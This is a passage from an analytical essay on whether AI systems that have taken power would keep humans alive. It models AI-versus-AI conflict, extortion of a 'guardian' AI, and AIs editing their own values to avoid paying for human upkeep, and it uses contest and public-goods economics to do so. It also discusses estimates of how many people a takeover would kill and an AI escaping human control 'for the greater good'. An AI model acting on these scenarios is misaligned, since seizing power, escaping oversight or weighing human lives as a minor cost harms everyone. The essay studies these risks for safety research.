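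Free-riding can also protect humans. If ten AI systems would all benefit from getting rid of humans, each may leave the attack to the others, and together they devote no more resources to it than one would alone.

Attackers that each want Earth for themselves must compete with one another as well as with the defender. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) gives formulas for such contests. Under these formulas, a defender that values human survival nine times as much as each of ten rivals values Earth wins 89 per cent of the time, barely less than against one such rival. The defender does much worse against two strong rivals. If each values Earth at least twice as much as the defender values human survival, the defender spends nothing.

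### War between AI systems

An attacker can have far more at stake than the value of Earth's resources. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says that AI systems in conflict may need to develop quickly or take resources from humans to win. He considers this the most likely reason humans would die after a takeover.

Suppose there are 1,000 equal systems and, as before, a rival that paused alone for a month to spare humans would lose 6 per cent of its holdings. The rival's stake is then 6 × 10⁻⁵ of all resources, or 60,000 times the billionth needed for human upkeep. A defender with equal holdings would need a stake nine times as large to have a 90 per cent chance of protecting humans. It would have to value human survival at more than half of its holdings, and it would spend about 5 per cent of them on defence. If it valued human survival at only one part in 100,000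 of its holdings, enough to cover upkeep ten times over, humans would have about one chance in 6,000 of surviving.

Soares, who wrote the post, replied that he doesn't expect long fights over resources because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, this danger would pass sooner, but one AI would then rule alone. Another participant thinks several groups of AI systems may well compete but would probably still work together to disempower humans, as rival colonial powers often did with the people they conquered. So AI systems at peace with each other might no longer need to hurry, but they might still leave humans out of the settlement.

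### Fear of what humans might build

AI systems might also attack humans to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that taking humans apart would be easier for an AI than protecting everything it owned from whatever they built next.

Even a remote danger of this kind could outweigh a slight concern for humans. Suppose an AI that holds most resources estimates a one-in-a-million chance that humans will build a rival that takes a tenth of all resources. Removing that danger is worth one ten-millionth of all resources to the AI, which is a hundred times the usual estimate of what keeping humans alive would take.

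Christiano expects this motive to fade as AI systems grow stronger. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans much lower than one in a billion while using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Weaker systems might not have that option, and he thinks they may kill many people during a takeover because they can't be sure of controlling humans otherwise.

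### Threats against a caring AI

An AI with no interest in Earth could still threaten humans to extract concessions from a guardian AI, meaning one that cares strongly about them and would bear large costs for them. The more the guardian cares, the more the rival can demand. If the rival expects to extract a fraction f of what human survival is worth to the guardian, then A = f × D, and the guardian's chance of winning is

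p = D ÷ (D + f × D) = 1 ÷ (1 + f).

The chance that humans survive doesn't depend on D, so a guardian that cares more doesn't make them any safer from this rival and only increases the resources spent on the contest. If f is one half, humans survive two thirds of the time, and the guardian uses resources equal to 22 per cent of what their survival is worth to it. An AI that cares only slightly attracts less extortion, since one that would give up only a billionth of its resources for humans has little to offer a blackmailer.

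A threat can succeed without anyone carrying it out. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that an aggressor could gain influence even while the risk of an attack falls. Humans might then stay alive while their guardian lost influence to its rivals with each concession. The guardian would do better if it could commit never to give in and its rivals believed it. But if one rival didn't believe it, that rival could carry out its threat and kill humans before the guardian had proved it was serious.

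### Deaths that slight concern would not prevent

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt draws a similar distinction between causes of death. He thinks slight concern for humans could prevent many deaths from industrial expansion, but not many from the takeover itself or from AI systems that want to kill people. Preventing those would take a strong motivation, such as an AI having human survival among its top priorities.

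He puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people at about 25 per cent. He guesses that if expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover kills about a quarter of people in expectation. He gives an 8 per cent chance of many deaths from AI systems that want to kill people, and suggests that such killing might serve as a threat and lead to outcomes worse than death.

Greenblatt thinks that having many rogue AI systems makes it more likely that one of them would benefit from mass deaths, for example in a pandemic. But he thinks an AI might spare people because it needs human allies for a while. In the discussion of Soares's post, he first gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and later lowered it to about 20 per cent.

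AI systems that care slightly about humans would prevent deaths from industrial expansion only if they weren't racing each other. In a race, a system that delayed by even a month could lose far more than it would give up for humans.

### Several AI police for every human

Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, rejects the claim that killing humans would be easier than watching them. In reply to Soares, he suggests that AI systems could assign several superintelligent police to each human, who could also help run the human habitat and control its technology. He thinks the police would use few resources compared with human bodies, and would need only the secure AI and robots that such a civilisation would already have everywhere else.

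The numbers support him even if police need far more power than he suggests. If each human had ten police, each running on 1,000 watts (both generous figures), 8 billion people would need 8 × 10¹³ watts. That is 100 times the energy in their food, but only about one part in 5 trillion of the Sun's output. AI systems that had just taken over would find this much harder to supply, since it is more than four times the energy the world uses today.

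Shulman's point holds best once AI systems are secure and one system, or a group that acts together, dominates the rest. The police then face only humans, who control almost nothing, so the police can win with very few resources. If AI systems were openly rivals, the police would also have to face other AI systems. Ten police per human could not stop a rival that can send a thousand equally capable attackers, and nothing else in such a civilisation would be reliably secure either.

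Rival AI systems also have to trust the police. If one AI controlled all the police, the others might suspect it of letting humans build weapons for its side. Joint control by several systems would do more to reduce that fear, but those systems would first have to reach some agreement.

### Whether AI favours attack or defence

The analysis so far assumes that a unit of resources is equally effective in defence and attack. If the defender needed 1,000 times as many resources to have the same effect, a defender with a stake of 9 would beat an attacker with a stake of 1 less than 1 per cent of the time, instead of 90 per cent.

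Attackers have a clear advantage when they can choose from many ways in. A defender that independently blocked each of 100 attacks with 99 per cent reliability would stop them all only 37 per cent of the time. In *Asymmetric Conflict*, Clark and Konrad (2007) study a defender that must hold every front against an attacker that needs to win only one. With many fronts, the defender's expected payoff falls to zero, even if defence is easier at each front, and the defender sometimes surrenders without a fight.

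Biology is the most worrying case because a dangerous pathogen copies itself and a single attacker can release it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers have a significant advantage here because developing a cure takes longer than creating a new threat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts, is more cautious, citing one study suggesting that biosecurity currently favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage.

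Evidence about software is mixed. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls the future balance between attackers and defenders unclear. An attacker needs only one critical flaw, but usually has to take several steps, and the defender may detect any of them. In a competition held by the American defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77 per cent of the planted flaws and repaired 61 per cent.

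*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that AI agents will help attackers more than defenders, partly because defenders struggle to predict how an attack will happen. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports research that found attack about 1,000 times cheaper than defence for one narrow kind of software sabotage, but it also suggests that defensive AI may restore the balance in the long run.

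*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested the question more directly by having AI agents attack and defend computers in live contests. It found no statistically significant difference between attack and defence when counting only defences that kept the computers' services running. This is evidence against a large advantage for attackers in that setting, though the study could have missed a modest one.

The balance may also change as both sides grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, model a system with a fixed number of hidden flaws, where attackers can use only the flaws that defenders haven't found. If there are 10 flaws and each side searches at random, with enough effort to find n of them, the attacker can expect to have

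n × (10 − n) ÷ 10

usable flaws. That is 2.5 when each side finds five, and none when each finds all ten. More effort first helps the attacker and then the defender. A rich AI civilisation might therefore secure its computers almost completely, while AI systems in the first years after a takeover could be in the most dangerous part of the range. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens for future work, and their result may not carry over, since nobody could prepare for every possible pathogen.

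Even technology that strongly favours defence is useless if nobody pays for it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about companies that neglect their computer security, and it applies equally to AI systems that each leave the defence of humans to the others.

### Making humans easier to defend

A defender can also save resources by making humans less worth attacking. If rivals want the land that people live on, moving them elsewhere removes most of the reason to attack. In the contest model, when the defender's stake is much larger than the attacker's, cutting the attacker's stake to a tenth cuts the resources the defender uses to about a tenth. However, relocated people take more resources to support, and moving them doesn't remove a rival's reason to attack if it wants humans as hostages.

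Shelters limit the ways an attack can reach people. A defender can't foresee every pathogen, but it can filter the air and water that enter a sealed building. However, shelters gather people into fewer places, which may make them easier to kill by more direct methods. Stored copies of people avoid this problem, because an attacker would have to find them all.

Hirshleifer offers a second contest model that suits conflicts with "sanctuaries and refuges". In Tullock's model, a side that spends nothing loses everything if the other side spends anything. In Hirshleifer's, the result depends on the difference between what the two sides spend, so the losing side can keep something. In his example, one side values the prize at 400 and spends about 66, while the other values it at 100, spends nothing, and still has a 6.7 per cent chance of success. Hidden refuges might give humans a similar chance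 even after their defender had stopped fighting.

### Deterring an attack

A caring AI could try to prevent attacks by threatening to punish them. Let L be what the punishment would take from the attacker, and q the chance that the defender identifies the attacker and carries it out. An attack that is certain to succeed is still not worth making if

q × L > A.

If the attacker's gain would equal a billionth of its holdings and the defender would catch it one time in ten, a punishment that takes slightly more than ten billionths of its holdings is enough to deter it. The defender might manage that by refusing to trade for a while. If the attacker's gain from a war would equal 6 per cent of its holdings, then with the same chance of being caught, the punishment would have to take more than 60 per cent of them, and only another war could do that. Deterrence works worst against an attacker that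 uses a pathogen, because the defender might never learn who released it.

Technology also affects how many weapons deterrence requires. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. When defence has a large advantage, a few arms can keep the peace. The states do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need many arms to deter each other and the wars that still break out are large.

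The threat must also be believable. Once humans were dead, punishing the attacker would use up the defender's resources without bringing anyone back. A defender might punish the attacker anyway to protect its reputation, or build machines in advance that would do so automatically. An AI that cared only slightly about humans would have little reason to do either if it expected the punishment to start a war.

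## Wanting humans to be helped compared with wanting to help

An AI that wants humans to be alive is satisfied if another AI saves them, but an AI that wants to save them itself is not. A third AI might want neither and only refuse to kill anyone. All three could care equally strongly, but only the first has a clear reason to let others spend the resources needed to save humans.

### Three reasons to give

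Economists who study charity describe these motives with utility functions, which show what a giver values. Let x be what an AI keeps for itself, g what it gives to humans, and G the total that all AI systems give, including g.

Pure altruism: U(x, G). The AI cares how much humans receive, no matter who provides it.

Warm glow: U(x, g). The AI values its own giving, apart from what the gift achieves.

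Impure altruism: U(x, g, G). The AI values both.

Andreoni (1989), in *Giving with Impure Altruism*, introduced impure altruism, the mixed form, because pure altruism predicted far more free-riding than economists saw among donors. EconPort's *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow* describes warm glow as a sense of "having done their thing" and says Andreoni calls people who give only for this feeling "egoistic". In an AI, warm glow would only mean that the AI reliably acts to increase its own gift.

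Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014), in *Why Do People Give?*, use a version of the mixed form that is easy to calculate with:

U = (1 − α − β) × ln x + α × ln G + β × ln g,

where α is the strength of altruism and β the strength of warm glow. Suppose there are two AI systems and the other one gives h. Let A and B be α and β multiplied by the first AI's wealth. If both motives are slight, the first AI gives until one more unit is worth the same to it given away or kept, which happens when

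A ÷ (g + h) + B ÷ g = 1.

A pure altruist has B = 0, so it gives A − h, or nothing once h reaches A. A warm-glow giver has A = 0, so it always gives B. In the table below, A + B = 10 and one unit is a billionth of the AI's wealth. The mixed giver has A = 9 and B = 1.

| The other AI gives | Pure altruist gives | Warm-glow giver gives | Mixed giver gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5.9 |
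| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 1.1 |

Crowding out is the fall in one party's contribution when another contributes more. It is complete for the pure altruist in the table and absent for the warm-glow giver. For the mixed giver, it is strong at first and weakens as others contribute more, because altruism stops mattering once humans have plenty. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues derive this weakening as a general property of the mixed model.

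Even a little warm glow could make a large difference when there are many AI systems. In the earlier example, each of 1,000 equal systems was willing to spend one part in 100 million of its wealth on humans. As pure altruists, they together gave only a hundredth of what humans needed. If a tenth of their concern were warm glow, each would give slightly more than a billionth of its wealth, and together they would just cover the cost.

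Under pure altruism, small transfers of wealth between givers don't change total giving. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, concludes that with mixed motives, moving wealth from less altruistic people to more altruistic ones raises it. Humans might therefore gain if the more altruistic AI systems became richer at the expense of the others.

### What can go wrong with warm glow

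A warm-glow giver doesn't free-ride, but it also doesn't check whether its gift helps, because human survival isn't part of its utility function U(x, g). An AI with this motive could send a token amount, or send food to people who needed air, and be just as satisfied.

A warm-glow giver also doesn't give more when others stop giving. If the other AI in the example cuts its gift from 5 units to nothing, a pure altruist raises its own from 5 to 10. The warm-glow giver still gives 10, even if humans now need 15. Crowding out is useful in this respect, because an AI that gives less when others give more will also raise its gift when they cut theirs.

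Many warm-glow givers can create the opposite problem. A thousand systems might each build a small refuge when one large refuge would protect people better. Systems with enough resources may be able to tolerate this waste, but the refuges would fail if each were too small to keep anyone alive.

An AI that wants to be the one helping humans might obstruct a better helper, while an AI that only wants humans to be helped would gladly let the better helper take over. People can eat only so much, so when one AI feeds them, they need less food from another. An AI that valued its own gifts would therefore lose something whenever a rival fed people first, and it would have a reason to keep the rival out or to keep humans dependent on itself.

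### Rules about one's own conduct

Agent-relative concern is about one's own actions rather than the total outcome. An AI might follow the rule "I must not kill humans" without caring how many humans there are. The rule applies whatever other systems do, so the AI can't rely on them to follow it in its place. If every AI followed such a rule, none would attack humans, and they wouldn't need to agree on which of them should hold back.

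A pure altruist is less reliable here than an AI with a rule against killing, which would refuse to ruin the atmosphere even if it expected another AI to do so anyway. A pure altruist with that expectation might as well join in and take its share of the resources, because its own restraint would save nobody.

A rule against killing gives an AI no reason to stop another AI from killing. It also doesn't clearly require the AI to feed anyone. The rule might require the AI to give people some support if it had taken the farmland they relied on, since starving people by taking their food is close to killing them. If another system had taken the farmland, the AI could let them starve without breaking its rule.

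To protect humans, the rule would also have to forbid contributing to harm that many systems cause together. Suppose 1,000 AI systems each give off two thousandths of the waste heat that people can tolerate. The total is twice the tolerable amount, but each system could truthfully claim that its heat alone would have harmed nobody. A rule that forbade only killing someone single-handedly would permit all of this heat.

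How strictly the AI follows the rule also matters. An AI that treats "I must not kill" as absolute would accept losing 6 per cent of its holdings in a race with its rivals rather than kill people, even if it cared about humans in no other way, but an AI that gives the rule only slight weight would break it to avoid a loss that large. An AI with an absolute rule, however, might have to let an attacker wipe out millions of people if the only way to stop the attack would kill a few.

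### Acting as one would want all to act

Another kind of concern, universalising concern, makes an AI ask what would happen if every system acted as it does. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, turn this idea into a formula. An altruist in their model adds a fraction of the other players' payoffs to its own. A moralist asks what its own payoff would be if each of the others copied it with probability κ. With two players, the moralist maximises

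(1 − κ) × (its payoff given what the other does) + κ × (its payoff if the other did the same).

A selfish player has κ = 0, and a player with κ = 1 considers only what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Here the players are AI systems, so an altruist in this model cares about other AI systems. Humans enter the model through each AI's own payoff, which is slightly higher if humans live.

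In Alger and Weibull's public goods game, altruists and moralists contribute the same amount if the altruists' fraction equals the moralists' κ. They can differ in coordination games, where players need to match each other's choices. In these games, moral concern, unlike altruism, can rule out an outcome in which everyone is stuck with a bad choice.

Moral concern could also prevent the outcome in which no AI system pays because one share alone would save nobody. Suppose there are 1,000 equal systems and each would pay up to ten equal shares to save humans. A moralist with κ = 0.2 imagines about 200 of the others copying it. If each paid six shares, together they would more than cover the cost, and six shares is less than the ten that human survival is worth to the moralist. It would therefore rather pay than have nobody pay. If the systems each already pay one share, none has a reason to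 change.

Partial moral concern is much less useful when every system must comply. If κ is 0.99, the chance that all 999 other systems copy the moralist is

0.99⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 23,000. If the others were already ruining the atmosphere, a slight concern for humans would give this moralist almost no reason to hold back. An AI with κ = 1 would hold back, because it ignores what the others are really doing.

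Ignoring what others do is also the main weakness of this kind of concern. If 600 of the 1,000 systems have κ = 1 and the other 400 are indifferent to humans, the 600 each pay one share and together cover 60 per cent of the cost. Humans may then die, even though the 600 could easily have paid the rest. A pure altruist would make up the shortfall if it could afford to.

### Upkeep, restraint and defence

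The table below applies each form of concern to the three things humans would need from AI systems. The entries follow from the definitions and are not findings about real systems.

| Form of concern | Upkeep | Restraint | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure altruism | Pays only if humans would otherwise go without | Holds back only if this changes what happens to humans | Leaves as much as possible to other defenders |
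| Warm glow | Gives a fixed amount, whether or not it is enough | Holds back only if it sees holding back as a gift | Spends a fixed amount, however strong the attacker |
| Rule against killing | Has little reason to pay | Holds back whatever others do | Has no reason to act |
| Universalising | Pays an equal share | Holds back reliably only if κ is close to 1 | Spends an equal share, even if too few others do |

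These motives provide least well for defending humans. A rule against killing doesn't lead an AI to defend them, and neither a warm-glow giver nor a full moralist adjusts its spending to the attacker's strength. A pure altruist does, but several pure altruists together spend no more than one would alone.

AI systems that care about each other may also find it harder to defend humans, because they may be unwilling to punish each other. Alger and Weibull give an example in which two players play a game repeatedly. Each gets 6 if both cooperate and 2 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Selfish players cooperate if they are patient enough, because each expects the other to stop cooperating for good after being cheated. Altruists who value the other's payoff at between a quarter and two thirds of their own can't cooperate in this way, however patient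 they are. They are still tempted to cheat, but they care too much about the other player to carry out the punishment. By the same formulas, moralists have this problem when κ is between a third and a half. Slight concern of either kind falls below these ranges, so threats of punishment would still be believable.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, mostly sets duties about the model's own conduct. Its highest-level rules, which users can't override, are largely prohibitions. They forbid models to contribute to catastrophic risks or cause direct physical harm to people. If two of these rules conflict, the model should do nothing. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, calls the structure a "deontological chain of command", meaning one based on duties.

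OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason not to rely more on concern for outcomes. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written for its AI model Claude, combines several forms of concern. It includes a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping in an attempt to kill or disempower most of humanity. These rules restrict Claude's own conduct and don't require it to stop anyone else. But the document also includes concern for outcomes, since Anthropic wants Claude to benefit the world at large, to weigh protection from harm against other values, and never to assume that refusing to help is automatically safe.

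The document's guidance on dangerous information combines concern for outcomes with concern for Claude's own conduct. Claude should consider whether its answer would make any difference, since the information may be freely available. But it shouldn't readily give instructions for making dangerous gases, even to someone who could find them elsewhere, because doing so would be out of character, which is a reason that an AI concerned only with outcomes would not have.

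Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to choose the best response to all of them. This is close to universalising, but Claude really does answer all those users, so it is choosing a policy for itself. Alger and Weibull's moralist imagines other players copying it, though they may not.

Claude also needn't act as the last line of defence against misuse, because Anthropic and the businesses that use Claude have their own safeguards. This is reasonable while those safeguards exist. In a world run by AI systems, each system might rely on the others for safeguards that none of them provides.

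Each approach has risks. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, explains that strict rules make models more predictable but can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post of the same title reports that some people think training a model to have long-term goals makes it more likely to decide that it must escape human control for the greater good.

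### Why stated aims prove little

The fact that a company wants its model to have certain values is not evidence that the model has them. OpenAI acknowledges that the models in its products don't yet fully follow its document. Anthropic prioritizes safety over Claude's own ethics mainly because it worries that it will fail to give Claude good values.

The documents are an especially poor guide to AI systems that have seized power. Anthropic forbids Claude, in a single sentence, to help kill everyone or disempower humanity. A Claude that had taken over would already have broken the second prohibition. It might still obey the first, just as a burglar may refuse to hurt anyone, but we couldn't count on that.

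The way companies train models gives some reason to expect models to care about their own conduct. Training mostly rewards or penalises what the model itself does, and a model rarely earns a reward because somebody else helped the user first. This could encourage warm glow and rules of conduct more than pure altruism, though that is a guess about how training generalises.

Good behaviour in training wouldn't show which motive a model had. In the example with two AI systems, all three kinds of giver give exactly 10 units when the other system gives nothing, so a developer who only watched a model help people on its own couldn't tell which kind it was. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues likewise argue that to measure altruism and warm glow separately in human donors, researchers must see how much people give at more than one level of giving by others. For AI models, developers would need to run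 tests where another helper is already at work and vary how much that helper does.

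## Whether AI systems could agree to share the cost

A thousand AI systems that each cared slightly about humans would all rather share the cost of keeping humans alive than let them die. People in a similar position often fail to reach a deal because negotiating takes effort and promises are hard to enforce. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to remove some of these obstacles.

The Coase theorem gives a reason for optimism. It holds that voluntary bargaining leads to an efficient outcome if property rights are secure, everyone is fully informed and negotiating costs nothing (as stated in Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011, *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*). AI systems might come closer to these conditions than people do.

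### Programs that read each other

AI systems are programs, and one program can read another. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how this could solve the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by refusing to cooperate, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

Suppose that two AI systems can each keep half of humanity alive. In this invented example, a system gives up 10 units to do so, and the result is worth 6 units to each system. The table shows what the first AI gains.

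| | The other AI pays | The other AI refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI pays | 2 | −4 |
| The first AI refuses | 6 | 0 |

The first AI is 4 units better off refusing, whatever the other AI does. The same is true for the other AI, so both refuse and humans die.

Now suppose each AI hands the decision to a program that can read the other's program before it acts. Both choose a program that pays if the other program is identical to it and refuses otherwise. The two programs match, so both AI systems pay and each gains 2. If either AI switched to a different program, the other AI's program would refuse to pay, and the AI that switched would gain nothing at best. Neither has a reason to switch, so the pair of programs is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

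Requiring identical programs is a weakness, since a trivial difference in wording would make both refuse to cooperate. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does what the other program would do against it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other program will cooperate. These programs don't need to be identical, and others can't exploit them.

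All these methods depend on the AI reading the same program that will run, but a rival might display one program and run another. Reading a modern AI model's code is also not enough to predict its behaviour, which depends on billions of numbers that researchers only partly understand.

Tennenholtz extends the result to any number of players. If one player uses a different program, all the others punish it as severely as the game allows. He proves that the players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least as much as it would get under this punishment. But one such outcome is that every program refuses to contribute. If the only possible punishment is to stop supporting humans, the systems would punish a single refusal by letting all humans die.

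### Merging into one agent

AI systems might also merge into a single agent that maximises the sum of their values. What follows is an illustration, since it is unknown whether AI systems could or would do this. Let vᵢ be the most that system i would give up to keep humans alive, and C the cost. The merged agent keeps humans alive if

v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N > C.

In the earlier example of 1,000 equal systems, each would pay at most a hundredth of the cost. The merged agent would value human survival at the sum of these amounts, which is ten times the cost, so it pays, although no member would have paid alone. It would pay even if 890 members were indifferent, because the other 110 would together value human survival at 1.1 times the cost.

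However, a member that wants humans dead has a negative v. If one system would give up ten times C to be rid of humans, it would outweigh the other 999 combined. The members would also have to agree on how much weight to give each system's values, and the more powerful systems might demand more weight for theirs.

Merging doesn't remove the incentive to free-ride either. If 999 systems merge, they will keep humans alive anyway, so a system that cares only about the result can stay out and keep the resources it would have contributed. It would need some other reason to join, such as protection from war.

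### Contracts that need enough signatures

An assurance contract is a promise to pay that binds only if enough others sign. Forethought was initially optimistic about such contracts but now doubts that they can reliably fund moral public goods.

If the contract takes effect only when every system that cares about humans signs, none of them can free-ride, because a single refusal cancels the deal. But a system might refuse by mistake, or because whoever drafted the contract misjudged what that system wanted. If each system independently signs 99 per cent of the time, a group of ten will all sign about 90 per cent of the time, but a group of a thousand almost never will.

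A contract that needs only 90 per cent of the signatures can survive some refusals, but it encourages each system to gamble that the others will sign. Suppose it needs 900 signatures from 1,000 systems. A system's signature makes a difference only if exactly 899 others sign. If more sign, it pays for nothing. Let B be the value of human survival to each system, t its payment and X the number of other systems that sign. Signing and refusing are equally attractive when

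P(X = 899) × (B − t) = P(X ≥ 900) × t.

In Forethought's example, the good is worth nine times what each signer contributes. Each person signs with a probability of about 89.5 per cent, and the contract takes effect only about 33 per cent of the time. The same numbers apply to 1,000 equal AI systems if each is willing to give up a hundred-millionth of its holdings and human survival takes a billionth of all resources.

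Forethought finds that a contract to share the cost is more likely to take effect in a larger population if people's values stay the same, because a larger group buys more of the good. But the benefits must be enormous. Even if 100 million people would each gain $900 from paying $1, the contract would take effect only 0.001 per cent of the time.

Human survival is different because its total cost is fixed. If each AI would give up a fixed fraction of its holdings, dividing power among more systems reduces B and t by the same proportion, so the benefit stays at nine times the payment. But each system's signature is less likely to change the outcome. The table below applies Forethought's method to this case.

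| Equal AI systems | Signatures required | Chance that the contract takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99% |
| 100 | 90 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | Under 0.1% |

Forethought also considers paying signers a small sum if the contract fails. This makes signing slightly more attractive, but parties would still face the main temptation, which is to refuse and hope the contract succeeds anyway. Forethought has spent less time on contracts with several rounds, where parties can see who has already contributed, but thinks some version might work.

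### Losing concern before the deal

A contract that takes effect only if every party signs might work if AI systems were perfectly rational and could see each other's preferences. Its drafter could include only systems that would certainly sign. Forethought argues that this creates a new way to free-ride, because an AI that expects such a contract could alter itself so that it no longer cares about humans. It would then have no reason to sign, so the drafter would leave it out. The others would use their own resources to keep humans alive, which is what the AI wanted before it altered itself. But every system has the same incentive, and if they all stop caring, none of them will contribute.

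In the example of 1,000 systems that would each pay up to a hundredth of the cost, at least 100 must still care about humans for the cost to be covered. Up to 900 could therefore erase their concern and humans would still live, but if 901 did so at the same time, humans would die. This would be worse than an ordinary failed contract, because systems that had erased their concern would not want to try again.

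The drafter could promise in advance to require a signature from every system that had ever cared about humans. An AI that erased its concern would then refuse to sign, which would cancel the whole deal. While it still cared, it would want to avoid that. But this works only if the drafter can check the systems' past values and commits before those values change. Forethought expects the drafter and the systems to race to commit first, and suspects that the problem may have no solution.

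When an AI's concern for humans is slight, the danger is smaller than it might seem. Altering its own values would save the AI only its share of the cost, about a billionth of its holdings, and it might consider that too little to justify the change. The change would also appeal only to an AI that cares solely about the result, since one that values its own giving would lose something it wanted.

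### Refusing to negotiate

Some AI systems might not negotiate at all. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that each party must first decide alone whether to take part, and only those who do can bargain. In their model, outcomes can range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs can prevent the efficient one. An AI system that cares only slightly about humans would gain so little from a deal that even a small transaction cost might keep it from negotiating.

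*Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation* (Saijo and Yamato, 2009) gives an example with two parties. If both join a scheme that charges each according to how much it values a public good, they produce 5 units, and the first party's utility is 4.22. If the first party stays out, the second still produces 3 units, and the first party's utility rises to 5.20 because it keeps its money. If the first party joins, the second also does better by staying out. Saijo and Yamato prove that no scheme meeting some mild conditions can always give every party a reason to join. For schemes like the one in the example, the cases in which everyone would join disappear as the group grows.

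However, their proof covers goods that people can produce in any quantity. Nishimura and Shinohara (2007), in *A Voluntary Participation Game through a Unit-by-Unit Cost Share Mechanism*, explain that the outlook is better for all-or-nothing goods. These have efficient equilibria in which every participant knows that the good will not be produced if it drops out. For example, if 900 of 1,000 AI systems were chosen to sign a contract, none of the 900 would gain by refusing. But all 1,000 would first have to agree on which 100 could avoid paying, perhaps by drawing lots.

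Systems that stay out at first might also join later. Okada's *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract* (2018) describes four players with equal budgets, where each unit a player contributes gives each of the four 0.4 units. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 1.6 times its budget. If one stays out, it ends up with 2.2 times its budget and the others with 1.2. All four can then gain by renegotiating so that the holdout contributes too. If they split the gain equally, the holdout ends up with 2.35 times its budget and the others with 1.35. Okada shows that, under certain conditions, renegotiation eventually brings everyone in, but humans who needed food could not wait through many rounds.

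Even with only two parties, one party's refusal to contribute can lower the quality of what they buy. Ellingsen and Paltseva imagine two families on an island who could share an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poorer one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they split the cost of the good one evenly, each gains 8. If one family refuses to contribute, the other buys the poorer cable and later sells the first family access for 10. The family that refused gains 10 and the buyer gains 5. An AI that had to pay for humans by itself might likewise choose shelters over a living Earth, and it could not charge the other AIs for knowing that humans were alive.

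In *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, Hong and Lim (2016) tested Dixit and Olson's model with people in a laboratory. The groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the model predicted, especially when they were large.

### What changes with a few large systems

Most of these obstacles to paying for upkeep are less serious when there are only a few large systems. Ten systems are less likely than a thousand to include one that refuses by mistake, and each has more reason to think its own contribution matters. If one system would pay the whole cost, no agreement is needed.

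A low cost helps only if the systems' concern is much larger than the cost. If 1,000 equal systems would each give up one part in a million of their holdings to keep humans alive, a contract requiring 900 signatures would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, but each system would also be willing to pay the full cost alone.

Agreements on restraint are harder. Even in a small group, an indifferent system might stop polluting only if the others compensated it, which would encourage systems that do care about humans to pretend they don't.

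### Taxation by a common AI government

A common government could avoid many of these problems by making every AI pay. Forethought currently considers taxation the best approach, with one government or a small number of them keeping the power to tax people for shared goods that they vote for. Dixit and Olson also conclude that a kind of coercion can restore efficiency.

If 600 of 1,000 equal AI systems cared slightly about humans, they could vote to tax everyone a billionth of their holdings. The other 400 would have to pay too, so the 600 wouldn't need to cover their share. If only 400 cared, they would need to win votes from the indifferent systems, perhaps by supporting something those systems wanted. The tax is so small that they might not have to offer much.

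Creating such a government can itself be a public good. Okada describes this as a second-order dilemma, in which everyone benefits from an institution that funds public goods but each would rather others set it up. AI systems would have other reasons to create a government, such as enforcing property rights and preventing war. If they had already created one, they would only need to hold one more vote to pay for human survival.

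Taxation also has drawbacks. Forethought points out that a minority may have to pay for goods it doesn't value while the goods it values most go unfunded. It also warns that a group that coordinates on shared goals may be easier to threaten with something all its members dislike. If a government of AI systems cared about humans, a rival could threaten humans to extract concessions from all the government's members at once.

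### Treating one's own choice as evidence

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) would not require a contract or a government. It starts from the idea that a very large universe may contain huge numbers of agents who reason in similar ways but can never communicate. An AI can treat its own choice as evidence of what these agents choose. If it contributes to something they all value, many of the others probably do too, and if it tries to free-ride, they probably do the same. Forethought argues that this removes the incentive to free-ride.

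Whether ECL gives an AI enough reason to pay depends on a ratio:

(similar agents that share its concern) ÷ (similar agents that share its private goals).

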